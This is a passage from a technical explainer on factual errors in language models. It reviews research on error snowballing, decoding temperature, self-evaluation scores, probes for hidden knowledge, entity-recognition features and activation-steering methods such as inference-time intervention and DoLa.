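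*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) explains the effect through associations between pieces of text. In its example, the words "Lion King" in the prompt make "Elton John" a more likely continuation. A wrong answer that a model has already written can likewise make the text that usually accompanies it more likely.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 have long since been replaced, but later work has found a similar pattern in newer open models. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) examined long replies from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and calculated the following ratio:

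relative risk = P(next claim is unsupported | this claim is unsupported) / P(next claim is unsupported | this claim is supported)

The ratio was 1.28 for the smallest model and 2.85 for the largest. Models may know little about some topics and get everything about them wrong, so the paper also calculated the ratio for only those replies that contained both supported and unsupported claims. The ratios fell to 1.08 and 1.71, but still increased with model size.

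These results are weaker evidence of snowballing than they appear. Neighbouring claims are often about the same detail, and a model that lacks that detail will get both wrong even if the first error has no effect on the second. The ratio can also rise because larger models make fewer errors after a supported claim, without making more after an unsupported one. A better test would replace a false claim with a true one, let the model continue, and count how many later errors disappear.

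For short factual questions, snowballing matters mostly when the model answers first and explains afterwards. The explanation is then a poor check on the answer, because the answer already influences what the model writes. Asking about the same claim in a new conversation avoids this problem.

### What a lower temperature can repair

Lowering the temperature helps when the right token is already the most probable. Suppose it has a probability of 0.6 and two wrong tokens have 0.25 and 0.15. Sampling picks the right one 60% of the time at temperature 1 and 81% at 0.5, and greedy decoding picks it every time. The gain is larger for long names. If a name has four tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, sampling at temperature 1 produces the full name only 66% of the time, while greedy decoding always produces it.

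Lowering the temperature can't supply a missing fact, and it makes the right answer less likely when a wrong token is the most probable. Raising the temperature makes the right answer more likely in the second case, but it also introduces errors on questions that greedy decoding gets right, so it is unlikely to improve overall accuracy if the model gives only one answer to each question.

The choice of temperature seems to matter for few questions, at least at low temperatures. *HACK* used WACK's six attempts per question, five of them sampled at temperature 0.5, and only 3–5% of the questions got a mixture of right and wrong answers. But a model can give six wrong answers even if the right answer has some probability. If the right answer has a probability of 0.2 at temperature 1 and a single wrong answer has 0.6, the right answer's probability falls to about 0.1 at temperature 0.5, and all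 five samples will miss it 59% of the time.

Someone investigating a wrong greedy answer should sample the same question perhaps 20 times at temperature 1, without nucleus sampling or other cut-offs, and group the answers by meaning. If the right answer is the largest group, the decoding rule caused the error, and a vote among the samples would correct it. If the right answer appears but a wrong one is more common, a vote will fail too, and another method is needed to pick out the right answer. If the right answer never appears, the model may still have stored the fact, and the next test to try is the completion task from WikiProfile.

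## Testing for answers a model recognises but does not produce

If the right answer never appears among a model's samples, a researcher can still show it to the model and test whether the model recognises it. Unlike the completion task, this test can be run without the passage the fact came from. The researcher needs a way to score a proposed answer, though, and different scoring methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same fact.

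### Asking whether an answer is true

The simplest score is P(True), the probability a model assigns to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is true. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested it on pretrained models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. When the largest model scored its own answers, those with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than its answers overall.

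Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 0.5 and poorly calibrated. Adding examples mostly improved calibration and did less to separate right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them also helped. But P(True) may then partly reflect how often the answer appears among those samples, which makes this version less suitable for finding answers the model rarely produces.

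Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate the probability that they would answer a question correctly, without seeing a proposed answer. They called this probability P(IK), for "I know". For each training question, they sampled 30 answers and used the fraction that were correct as the target. They then tested the largest model on new trivia questions. P(IK) was higher for a question the model usually got right than for one it usually didn't in about 86% of such pairs. P(IK) also depended on text in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article with the answer (Idaho).

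P(IK) can't reveal facts that a model recognises but doesn't produce, because it predicts how often the model produces the right answer. For such a fact, a perfectly accurate P(IK) would be close to zero. P(True) doesn't have this limitation, since it scores any answer the researcher proposes.

### When a model's answers and its checks disagree

A model can give an answer and then reject it. In 2023, ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but replied "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*. For closed-book questions, they had each model write one correct and one misleading answer, then choose the correct one from the pair, shown in random order. They used pairs because a model that approved every answer would otherwise look perfectly consistent.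 GPT-4 chose the answer it had offered as correct 95.3% of the time, compared with 89.6% for GPT-3.5 and 79.9% for Alpaca-30B, an open model. GPT-4's average across five kinds of task was 75.8%, because it did much worse on arithmetic and on conflicting instructions.

These figures provide little evidence about unexpressed knowledge. If a model offers Erik Dahl as the lighthouse's designer and then chooses Dahl again, it is consistent and wrong. If it rejects Dahl, it shows that it knows the correct answer, Marta Lind, only if her name happened to be the misleading alternative. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter test, which compares the scores a model gives a whole set of candidate answers when generating them with the scores it gives when checking them. The paper reported large gaps between the two in question answering and other tasks, and introduced a training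 method that reduced the gap by 31.8% on average.

More recent experiments suggest how the gap arises. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on 150 invented facts. The models learned to check each kind of fact before they could produce it. After further training on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the invented ones collapsed, while their ability to check them declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher level. So a model that recognises an answer it can't produce may have only partly learned the fact, or may have begun to forget it.

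The gap also exists in large commercial models. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, and it gave the right score 50% of the time. When they proposed a score instead, it accepted 80% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the false ones, for an average accuracy of 84%.

Comparing 50% with 84% overstates the difference, because guessing helps much more with a yes-or-no question. A model that knew half the scores and guessed on the rest would average 75% as a checker. To average 84%, it would have to recognise 68% of the scores and guess on the others. After correcting for guessing, the gap is therefore about 18 percentage points, and partial knowledge may explain some of it. A model that remembers only that a game was low-scoring can reject some false scores without being able to produce the true one.

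A model may also accept an answer only because it is familiar. When Davidson and colleagues changed an invented fact by further training, the models produced only the new answer but accepted both the old and the new one. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 made a similar mistake with the weekly American pop charts. When asked whether a song was number three in a given week, for example, they were less likely to say no if it had been number three in a neighbouring week than if it was a random song from the top ten. A model's "yes" to the right answer is therefore weak evidence on its own, and the test also has to include wrong answers that would seem familiar.

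### Scoring right answers against wrong ones

Gekhman and colleagues built their definition of knowledge on such comparisons. For a question q, let A be the set of right answers and W the set of plausible wrong ones, each in all its wordings. A scoring function S gives every answer a number. The degree to which the model knows the fact, according to S, is:

K = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, w)) / (|A| · |W|), for a in A and w in W

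K is the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher. A tie counts as a failure. If a question has several phrasings, K is the average over all of them. A second measure, K*, is 1 if the right answer scores higher in every pair and 0 otherwise.

K depends on the scoring function, and Gekhman and colleagues distinguish two types. An external function uses only the probabilities the model gives to tokens. They tested three: the probability of the answer given the question, P(a | q); the same probability adjusted for length, by taking the nth root for an answer of n tokens; and P(True). An internal function can also use the network's intermediate values, and they used a probe for this.

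The question about the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine, shows how much the choice matters. The table gives Gemma 2 9B's scores for two right and four wrong answers. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives eight pairs.

| Answer | Right? | P(a \| q) | Adjusted for length | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
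| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Answer probability ranks "Volvo" above every wrong answer except "BMW", but ranks "Volvo Buses" above none, so K is 3/8. Adjusting for length favours longer answers and moves "BMW Group" just above "Volvo", so K falls to 2/8. P(True) ranks "Volvo Buses" above three wrong answers and level with "BMW Group", and ranks "Volvo" above two, so K is 5/8. Only the probe ranks both right answers above all the wrong ones, so K* is 1 for the probe and 0 for the other three methods.

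Both P(True) and the probe would fail here as yes-or-no tests with a cut-off of 0.5. P(True) would accept four answers, two of them wrong, and the probe would reject all six. The probe succeeds only at ranking the answers, and it scores "Volvo" just 0.015 higher than "BMW Group".

A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if:

average K of an internal function > average K of the best external function + Δ

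Here Δ is a margin large enough to rule out chance. Gekhman and colleagues required the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

### The gap in three models

They measured K for the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, using about 1,700 questions per model. The questions ask who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product, or which record label represents a musician. The answers are hard to guess and leave little room for dispute.

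The researchers could not score everyone a person might be married to, so they took the candidates from the model itself. Each model gave one greedy answer and 1,000 samples at a temperature of 1, which produced plausible wrong answers. The samples lacked the reference answer on 64% of questions, so the researchers added it.

Another model, Qwen2.5 14B, judged whether each candidate meant the same as the reference answer. Gekhman and colleagues checked 1,080 of its judgments by hand and estimated that 91–100% of the answers it accepted were right, depending on the type of question. A rule that accepted only exact matches would have missed 60–81% of the right candidates.

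The probe was a linear classifier that read the model's internal state after a question and a candidate answer. It was trained on 2,000 other questions, all of which the model had answered correctly with greedy decoding. Each question supplied that right answer and one wrong answer, sampled at a high temperature. Using a right and a wrong answer to the same known question prevents the probe from doing well just by detecting whether the model knows the subject. A probe could do that if it were trained in the usual way, on whatever the model answers, because most right answers would come from questions the model knows and most wrong ones from questions it doesn't.

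The probe had a higher average K than any external score for every model and every type of question. The average relative gap between the probe and the best external score was 40% (for example, a K of 0.70 against 0.50). The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external score, and for Llama it was far ahead of the other two. Llama could therefore still recognise, when asked, much of what it failed to produce, so its small gap doesn't mean that it can produce what it has stored.

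### Right answers that never appear in the samples

On 56% of questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. On 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. Such cases made up 7.2% of questions under a stricter condition, where Gekhman and colleagues required that no right answer appear in the samples and that the reference answer's probability be below 0.01.

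Luck alone can't explain this. The samples for the marriage questions contained more than 200 different answers per question on average, so a random ranking would rarely put the right one first.

The researchers then tested whether a model could answer better by reranking, which means generating many candidate answers and choosing among them. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly with each method.

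| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random sample | 16.4 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 13.3 |
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Majority vote | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Most probable whole answer | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Highest probe score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Highest probe score, reference answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
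| Perfect selection | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

Generating 1,000 samples and choosing one with the probe raised accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points over greedy decoding. Adding the reference answer to the candidates raised it by another 8.3 points, but a real system wouldn't have that answer to add.

Perfect selection means choosing a right answer whenever the samples contain one, so its score is the model's pass@1,000. That score was more than 20 points above the probe's. Some of the difference could be knowledge the probe failed to detect, but a model that makes 1,000 attempts will also sometimes be right by luck.

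A model's gap in K poorly predicts how much reranking will help. Gemma had the largest gap but gained only one point from reranking with the probe, while Llama had the smallest and gained more than three. K counts every correctly ordered pair, but reranking helps only when a right answer ranks first. The reranking comparison also omits P(True), which had the highest K of the external scores and needs no training, so it is unclear how much of the gain requires a probe.

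More sampling would do little to close the gap. An answer with probability p appears at least once in n samples with this probability:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the probability of sampling the answer is 0.0001, 1,000 samples have only about a 10% chance of including it, and it takes about 6,900 samples to reach 50%. If the probability is ten times smaller, it takes about 69,000. Extra samples were already adding little well before 1,000. When Mistral answered questions about authors, the last 200 samples added only 0.003 to the total probability of the answers found so far.

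Extra samples also add new wrong answers, any of which might outscore the right one. A majority vote avoids this problem, but more samples only make it more likely to choose the model's most probable answer, which is usually wrong on these questions.

A better approach may be to get candidate answers from outside the model. If a database lists every bus manufacturer, P(True) or a probe can score them all, including those the model would never name. This is practical for manufacturers and record labels but not for spouses.

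### How much of the gap is hidden knowledge

The definition of hidden knowledge compares the probe with the best possible external score, but nobody can test every possible score. Gekhman and colleagues tried three, and also asked the models to state their confidence as a number, which worked poorly. A better external score would lower the 40% figure, so it is an upper estimate of this probe's advantage over the best score based on output probabilities, but a better probe would raise it.

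Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most of what such studies call hidden knowledge is already present in the output probabilities. They asked Qwen3 0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, followed from sets of premises. The model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. Given one valid and one invalid conclusion, a probe scored the valid one higher 96% of the time. But the difference between the model's logits for "YES" and "NO" was also higher for the valid conclusion 89% of the time.

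The model kept answering "YES" because the "YES" logit was always the higher of the two, even for invalid conclusions. Requiring a larger difference between the logits before counting the answer as "YES" raised accuracy to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe ranked conclusions correctly only 0.8 percentage points more often than the logits did.

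This criticism applies to studies that compare a probe with a model's yes-or-no replies, but less to Gekhman and colleagues' work. K only compares answers to the same question, so it isn't affected if the scores are all too high. They also calculated P(True) from only the two answer tokens, which ranks candidates in the same order as the difference between the two logits, and their probe still did better than P(True).

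The probe's advantage in ranking almost disappeared in a model about as large as theirs, which does count against them. The tasks may explain this, because Villuri and colleagues tested logic and maze problems rather than factual questions. Their prompts contained all the necessary information, while a closed-book question requires the model to retrieve a fact from its weights.

Some of the probe's success might also come from its training on 2,000 labelled questions of the same four types, whereas P(True) had no examples. To guard against this, Gekhman and colleagues removed test questions from the training set. For marriages, they also made sure that nobody who was the subject of a question in one set was the answer to a question in the other. The probe did nearly as well with half the training data, and as a linear classifier it has little capacity to store facts. It can't simply have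 learned to prefer probable answers either, since it often ranked an answer with almost no probability first.

The probe could still have learned a shortcut, preferring names written the way Wikidata writes them. Every right answer in the training set exactly matched the reference answer, while the wrong ones were high-temperature samples, which are more likely to be oddly worded. The reference answers that the researchers added to the test are also written in Wikidata's style. This shortcut can't fully explain the results, because many of the sampled wrong answers are also ordinary, well-formed names. A simple check would be to add a false answer in the same style, such as the spouse of someone else in the dataset, and count how often the probe ranks it first.

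A baseline that uses only the text of the answers would also help. When Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions instead of judging them, ten visible features, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes.

Research on related probes gives more reasons for caution. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) found that a model's internal states predict its correctness on factual questions better than another model's states do, but only by about 5%, and only where the models disagree. Much of what such probes detect may therefore be how hard a question is, although ranking answers to the same question avoids that problem. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that models produce false answers based on strong associations through nearly the same internal computations as true ones. "BMW" for the B58 looks like such an answer. The probe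 rejected it, but may fail on others.

Another prompt might also bring out some of the "hidden" facts. The definition averages K over all phrasings of a question, but the experiment used only one. Gekhman and colleagues say they didn't try to optimise the instructions and that a carefully written prompt might do much better. The completion task that Calderon and colleagues used could measure the improvement. If a model writes "Volvo Buses" when given the start of an encyclopedia article about the B58, it can produce the fact, even though the plain question doesn't elicit it. The 7.2% of questions with a top-ranked answer that never appeared would be a good place to start.

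These doubts are more about how large the gap is than whether it exists. The gap appeared in all 12 combinations of model and question type, and the experiments with invented facts also show that models can recognise answers they can't yet produce. The 40% figure is best read as a result for one probe, three external scores and one prompt per model.

### Larger models

Gekhman and colleagues used models of 7 to 9 billion parameters because generating and judging so many answers takes a lot of computation. There seems to be no direct replication on much larger models. The closest study is *Revealing economic facts* (2025), which covered models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, including one trained to reason at length. A linear model trained on the models' internal states, with only a few dozen labelled examples, often estimated economic statistics, especially less common ones, more accurately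 than the models' written answers did.

This is weaker evidence of hidden facts than it may seem. Economic statistics are often related, so a linear model can estimate a region's unemployment rate from signs of its wealth and industry, even if the language model never stored the rate. The name of a bus manufacturer is much harder to work out this way.

Outsiders can't train a probe on a commercial model without access to its internal states, so the evidence for these models comes only from their replies. GPT-5.4's results on basketball scores suggest that much larger models still have a sizeable gap between recognising and producing answers, at least for moderately obscure facts. Giving the model more time to reason didn't close the gap.

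Someone investigating a particular error in such a model can ask it to choose between the right answer and several wrong ones it has generated, then repeat the question with the answers in different orders. If the model keeps choosing the right answer, it has probably stored the fact in some form. If it doesn't, the completion task may still show that the fact is stored.

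## Reading and changing the model's internal states

A researcher with access to a model's weights can read its internal states while it computes an answer, or change them and see whether the answer changes. Each token in the text has an internal state, a list of a few thousand numbers, which the network's layers update one after another (Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers). The last token's final state determines the probability of each possible next token.

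### How recall proceeds through the layers

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) worked out the steps by which a language model usually recalls a fact. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* summarises their account as follows. Given the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of", the early layers first add information about Obama to the states of the tokens in his name. In the middle layers, attention (the mechanism that moves information between tokens) carries this information to the last token, "of". The upper layers then extract the requested attribute, "Honolulu".

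An answer could go wrong at any of these steps. If the model never learned anything about the subject, the early layers can add little information about it. Even if the model has stored the fact, the information may not reach the last token, or the upper layers may extract the wrong attribute.

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, found evidence that some recall failures happen fairly early. They tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on PopQA questions, and looked for questions that a model answered correctly with one prompt format and wrongly with another. They then copied the last token's state from the successful run into the failed one, three-quarters of the way through the layers. The correct first token then ranked highest in 56–89% of cases, compared with 0–12% when the copied state came from a different question. So by that point the successful run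 had already gathered much of the information it needed, while the failed run hadn't. There were only 18 to 45 pairs of runs per model, so the percentages are rough.

Ruscio and Thompson also checked whether the right answer was visible in the middle layers when the model answered wrongly. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier state, skipping the remaining layers. In 23–42% of failures, the right answer's first token had a higher peak score than any of up to eight wrong answers of the same kind. A random ranking of nine answers would put the right one first about 11% of the time, so a fair part of this is luck. Two other ways of reading the states gave similar totals, but all three agreed on only 10–16% of failures.

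### Probes for true and false answers

To train a probe for truthfulness, a researcher has the model answer many questions, marks each answer right or wrong, and records the state at a chosen layer and token. Most probes then use logistic regression:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the state, and training sets the weights w and the constant b.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a classifier on the internal states of models reading true and false statements. On a topic it hadn't been trained on, the classifier was 71–83% accurate, depending on the model. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) trained a probe without labeling any statements true or false. They turned each question into a pair of opposite statements and trained the probe to give the two statements probabilities that add up to one and aren't both near one half. *The Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes this as a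 way to find what a model has encoded even when its output is false. But opposite statements differ in more than their truth, so the probe may find a different property.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, asked which token a probe should read. Earlier studies mostly used the last token of the reply or question. But in a reply such as "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right. The researchers called such tokens the exact answer tokens and used a language model to find them when simple matching failed. They let four models answer freely and trained probes on up to 10,000 replies per dataset.

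The table shows results on TriviaQA, measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Scoring answers at random gives 0.5.

| Score | Mistral 7B, base | Llama 3 8B, base | Mistral 7B, tuned | Llama 3 8B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) for the exact answer | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Lowest token probability in the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
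| Probe at the end of the question | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Probe at the end of the reply | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Probe at the last exact answer token | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The probe did better in every model when it read the exact answer, and it improved most in the tuned Mistral. But in the base models it did no better than the lowest probability among the answer's tokens, which needs no training. The probe did better than this probability only after instruction tuning, which made the probabilities less informative but left the probe about as accurate. Its advantage was larger on some other tasks. On questions about who played a film role, the same probe beat the lowest token probability in all four models.

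Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, got worse results from probes. On 500 TriviaQA questions, a confidence score based on token probabilities beat the probe in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. For the tuned Qwen2.5 7B, the AUC was 0.75 for confidence and 0.67 for the probe. But their probes had only a few hundred training examples and read the first few positions of the reply, regardless of where the answer appeared, so these results are weak evidence against a probe placed at the answer.

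### Transfer to other questions

A probe is much less useful if it works only on the kind of question it was trained on. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the other nine. Most scored above 0.5, but they rarely beat a simple score based on the answer's logits. The comparison also favored the probes, because it counted a probe as successful even if it consistently ranked wrong answers above right ones.

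Probes transferred only between tasks that need similar skills, such as TriviaQA, the film questions and HotpotQA, which all require facts from memory. A probe trained on trivia may therefore work on other factual questions, but it first needs testing on a labelled sample of them.

### Right answers the model rarely gives

Orgad and colleagues also used the probe to choose among 30 sampled answers to each question. When asked which town in southeast Wales became a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 2000, the tuned Mistral answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon" once. The probe picked "Blaenavon", which is correct. Gekhman and colleagues later developed this approach further in *Inside-Out*.

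The table shows the percentage of TriviaQA questions answered correctly. The last two columns cover only questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time but gave the right answer at least once.

| Model | All: greedy | All: majority vote | All: probe | Usually wrong: random sample | Usually wrong: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 63 | 65 | 62 | 20 | 27 |
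| Llama 3 8B, base | 66 | 68 | 68 | 18 | 35 |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 63 | 67 | 71 | 15 | 53 |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned | 69 | 71 | 73 | 22 | 43 |

On questions that the tuned Mistral usually got wrong, the probe chose the right answer 53% of the time, compared with 15% for a random sample. This is good evidence that the model's states can favour an answer it seldom produces. But the probe also rejected some right answers, so on questions that the model mostly got right, it was correct 89% of the time, compared with 99% for a majority vote. Its overall gain over a majority vote was therefore four percentage points in the tuned Mistral, two in the tuned Llama and none in the base models.

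### What the probes detect

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (first released in October 2025 as *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know*) argues that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something about the subject. A model that has learned a strong link between Barack Obama and Chicago may use it to answer correctly that he studied there, or wrongly that he was born there. The paper calls the wrong answer an associated hallucination. If the model knows nothing about Brenda Johnston and says she was born in Portland, that is an unassociated hallucination.

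To tell the two types apart, the study blocked attention from the tokens of the subject's name and measured how much the next-token distribution changed. An error counted as associated if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers. The 12,293 questions asked for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. Llama 3 8B answered 3,506 correctly and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors.

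The next table shows how well several signals separated each type of error from correct answers, again by AUC.

| Signal | Llama 3 8B, associated | Llama 3 8B, unassociated | Mistral 7B, associated | Mistral 7B, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's state | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
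| Agreement between five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 |

All four signals worked well on unassociated errors and poorly on associated ones, because the two kinds of error leave the last token in different states. In unassociated errors, little information about the subject reaches the last token, so its state depends mostly on the prompt's wording and stays similar across questions. At layer 25 of Llama, the average similarity between states (on a scale where identical directions score 1) was about 0.5 for unassociated errors and about 0.2 for both associated errors and correct answers.

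The study selected its associated errors in a way that makes them especially hard to detect. These errors all depend on the subject more than the average correct answer does, while many of the correct answers the study compares them with depend on it less than average. This selection may partly explain the low AUC for answer probability.

The study's results conflict less with Orgad and colleagues' than the two titles suggest. One reason is that an AUC over all errors is an average of the AUCs for each type of error, weighted by how common the type is. Only 16% of Llama's errors were associated, meaning they came from a strong but wrong association, so AUCs of 0.69 for these errors and 0.93 for the rest would average about 0.89. A probe can therefore score as well as Orgad and colleagues' did and still miss many associated errors.

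Second, the probes read different tokens. The later study's probes read the prompt before the model had answered, so they could detect whether the model had recalled something but not whether the answer fitted the question. Orgad and colleagues' best probe read the answer itself. It could also be used to choose between answers to the same question, which a measure of the subject's familiarity couldn't do. But it might still measure how strongly the model links each answer to the subject, rather than whether the answer is true. Testing a probe at the exact answer token on associated errors alone would help settle this.

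Until then, a low probe score is a good reason to distrust an answer, but a high score is weaker evidence that the answer is right, particularly for a well-known subject. In Llama's results, about 29% of errors were associated for the most popular people, compared with about 1% for the least popular.

### Known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signals inside Gemma 2 models that mark a name as familiar. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an internal state into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features became active for people, films, songs and cities the model could recall facts about, and others became active for those it couldn't.

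These features also affected the answers. When the researchers strengthened an "unknown" feature, the chat model declined questions about well-known subjects. When they strengthened a "known" feature, it made up details about subjects it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of features that favours declining to answer is active by default, and features for familiar names suppress it. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer when asked about an invented name, Michael Batkin. Strengthening the features for familiar names makes it guess a sport for Batkin.

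This mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but hasn't stored the fact in question. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper that he didn't write. Anthropic attributes this to his name being familiar enough to suppress the default refusal, even though the model couldn't recall a suitable paper. Training a model to decline more reliably, which a later section covers, has to account for the difference between recognising a name and having stored the fact the user wants.

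### Steering towards true answers

If a probe can find a direction in the internal states that separates true answers from false ones, moving the states along that direction might make the model more accurate. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Inference-Time Intervention*. The method changes the outputs of attention heads, the separate units that carry information between tokens:

1. Train a probe on the output of every head, using true and false answers.
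2. Keep the heads whose probes are the most accurate.
3. For each of these heads, find the direction θ from the average output for false answers to the average for true ones.
4. Shift each chosen head's output h whenever the model generates a token: h ← h + α · σ · θ

The researcher chooses the strength α, and σ measures how much the head's outputs normally vary along θ. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, the method raised the truthfulness score of Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, from 32.5% to 65.1%.

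A gain on misconceptions may not carry over to obscure facts. A model that becomes more sceptical gives better answers about popular myths, but scepticism doesn't supply an architect's name. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) reports results for the method on factual questions, using the chat version of Llama 2 7B. The score rose from 49.5 to 56.5 on a multiple-choice version of Natural Questions, and from 61.2 to 66.5 on one of TriviaQA. It measured how much of the probability on the options went to right answers. That share can rise without changing which option is most probable, so the results don't show that the model would write more right answers when it isn't given options.

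Roy and colleagues did check written answers. In each of seven models, they took the direction that separated right from wrong TriviaQA answers and shifted the model's internal state along it just before the answer, trying six strengths. No wrong answer became right. But they changed only one layer at one position, while inference-time intervention changes many attention heads at every token. Their result mainly shows that a direction that helps detect errors may not help correct them.

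This may be because a general direction for truth doesn't specify which answer is true. Ruscio and Thompson tested a more specific change, raising the final state's support for the right first token to a level typical of the model's successes. The right token then ranked first in 83–92% of failures, compared with less than 1% after a random change of the same size, but the model completed the full answer correctly in only 30–38% of failures. The method can't serve as a remedy because it requires knowing the answer in advance.

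Ruscio and Thompson found that failures were no easier to correct when the right token had been visible in the middle layers. Among failures with similar gaps between the right and the winning token, the change worked somewhat less often on those where the right token had been visible. They also tried removing a direction associated with common words, because it often gave the winning token an advantage, but this corrected only 2–5% of failures.

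### Contrasting early and late layers

DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers", doesn't need a probe. Chuang, Xie and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023, reasoned that factual knowledge emerges in the later layers, so a token whose probability rises a lot between an earlier layer and the last one is more likely to be factual. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the score of a token x as:

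F(x) = log( q_L(x) / q_l(x) )

Here q_L is the final layer's distribution, and q_l is the distribution from applying the output step to an earlier layer l. A softmax turns the scores into new probabilities. DoLa excludes any token whose final probability is below a set fraction of the top token's, because even a very unlikely token can have a high ratio.

With made-up numbers and a cut-off of one tenth, the method would correct the earlier example about Australia's capital:

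| Token | Earlier layer | Final layer | Ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Canberra | 0.05 | 0.40 | 8 | 0.80 |
| Melbourne | 0.002 | 0.02 | 10 | Excluded |

Chuang and colleagues reported gains of 12 to 17 percentage points on TruthfulQA for the first Llama models. *Steering off Course* (2025) found that these gains mostly didn't carry over to other models. Except for Llama 1 and Pythia (an older family of open models), the improvements on most measures weren't statistically significant, and changing the settings made little difference. Even Llama 1's gain was much smaller, though still substantial, when the evaluation used the new probabilities instead of the raw scores.

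The likely reason is that, as *Steering off Course* found, the probabilities of correct and incorrect tokens start to rise at the same layer. Suppose that "Sydney" and "Canberra" both have a probability of 0.0001 in the earlier layer, and probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 in the final layer. The ratios of final to earlier probability are then 5,000 and 4,000, so "Sydney" still ranks first after the contrast.

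DoLa is also meant to adapt to each token by choosing the earlier layer whose distribution differs most from the final layer's. But *PruneCD* (2025) found that in Llama 3.1 8B, DoLa almost always chose the lowest layer in the allowed range. When the range was layers 16 to 31, it chose layer 16 throughout the TriviaQA and TruthfulQA examples, whether or not the token carried factual information.

Anyone trying inference-time intervention or DoLa on closed-book questions should compare the model's written answers with those from greedy decoding, and count how many change from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong.

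## Letting the model reason before it answers

Few of the methods that change a model's internal states turn wrong answers into right ones, and all of them need access to the weights. Letting a model think before it answers doesn't need that access. Thinking obviously helps with arithmetic, where each written step supplies something the next one needs. But a question like "Who designed the Kelmar lighthouse?" has no steps to work through. The model either retrieves the name or it doesn't, so it isn't clear how thinking would help.

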